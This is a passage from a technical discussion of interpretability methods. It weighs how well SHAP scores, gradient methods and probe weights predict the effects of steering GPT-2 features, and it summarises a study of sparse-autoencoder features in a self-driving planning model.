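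SHAP was used here to explain the probe, not GPT-2, and its scores only weakly predicted the effects of steering GPT-2. The rank correlation between a feature's SHAP score and the size of its steering effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were -0.05 and -0.16, neither clearly different from zero. On the neural network, SHAP scores correlated much more strongly with those from two gradient-based methods (0.42 to 0.80 among the three), but these methods were no better at predicting the direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them describes the model correctly.

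Averaging may partly explain why the SHAP scores failed to predict the direction of steering. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one sentence is the probe's weight for that feature multiplied by the difference between the feature's activation on that sentence and its average activation. Over many sentences these differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the averaged score is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the direction of steering was 0.41.

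That result is close to the low end of Guo and colleagues' steering results, though it looks better than the probe signs in their ablation test. If both quantities are roughly normal and centred on zero, a correlation of 0.41 means that about 64% of the signs match. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest activation, their probes had the right sign in 65% to 83% of pairs. Both results come from steering only at the last token, where the probes read activations. In the ablation test, many features acted only at earlier tokens, which the probe didn't read.

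The two-word measure of sentiment also limits what any method could achieve. The measure moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, and 70% of the time when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results from a model that plans a car's path. The model's inputs are one camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The paper groups SAE features that tend to activate together, and its four groups correspond to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The most active group indicated the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less surprising given that the route is an input to the same part of the network that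 the SAE reads.

They then raised and lowered single features on the scenes where each was most active. The car's sideways position, curvature and braking changed predictably and in a consistent direction as the strength increased. A car's path is also easier to measure than a theme in text, so the experimenter doesn't need a judge to decide whether the intervention worked.

Even if a feature produces a consistent response, its natural associations may not predict the direction of that response. Suppose a feature is active during left turns. Amplifying it might turn the car further left, but if the feature's role is to stop the car from turning too sharply, amplifying it would straighten the path. Both responses would be equally consistent, so testing whether the associations predict the effects would require comparing their signs feature by feature.
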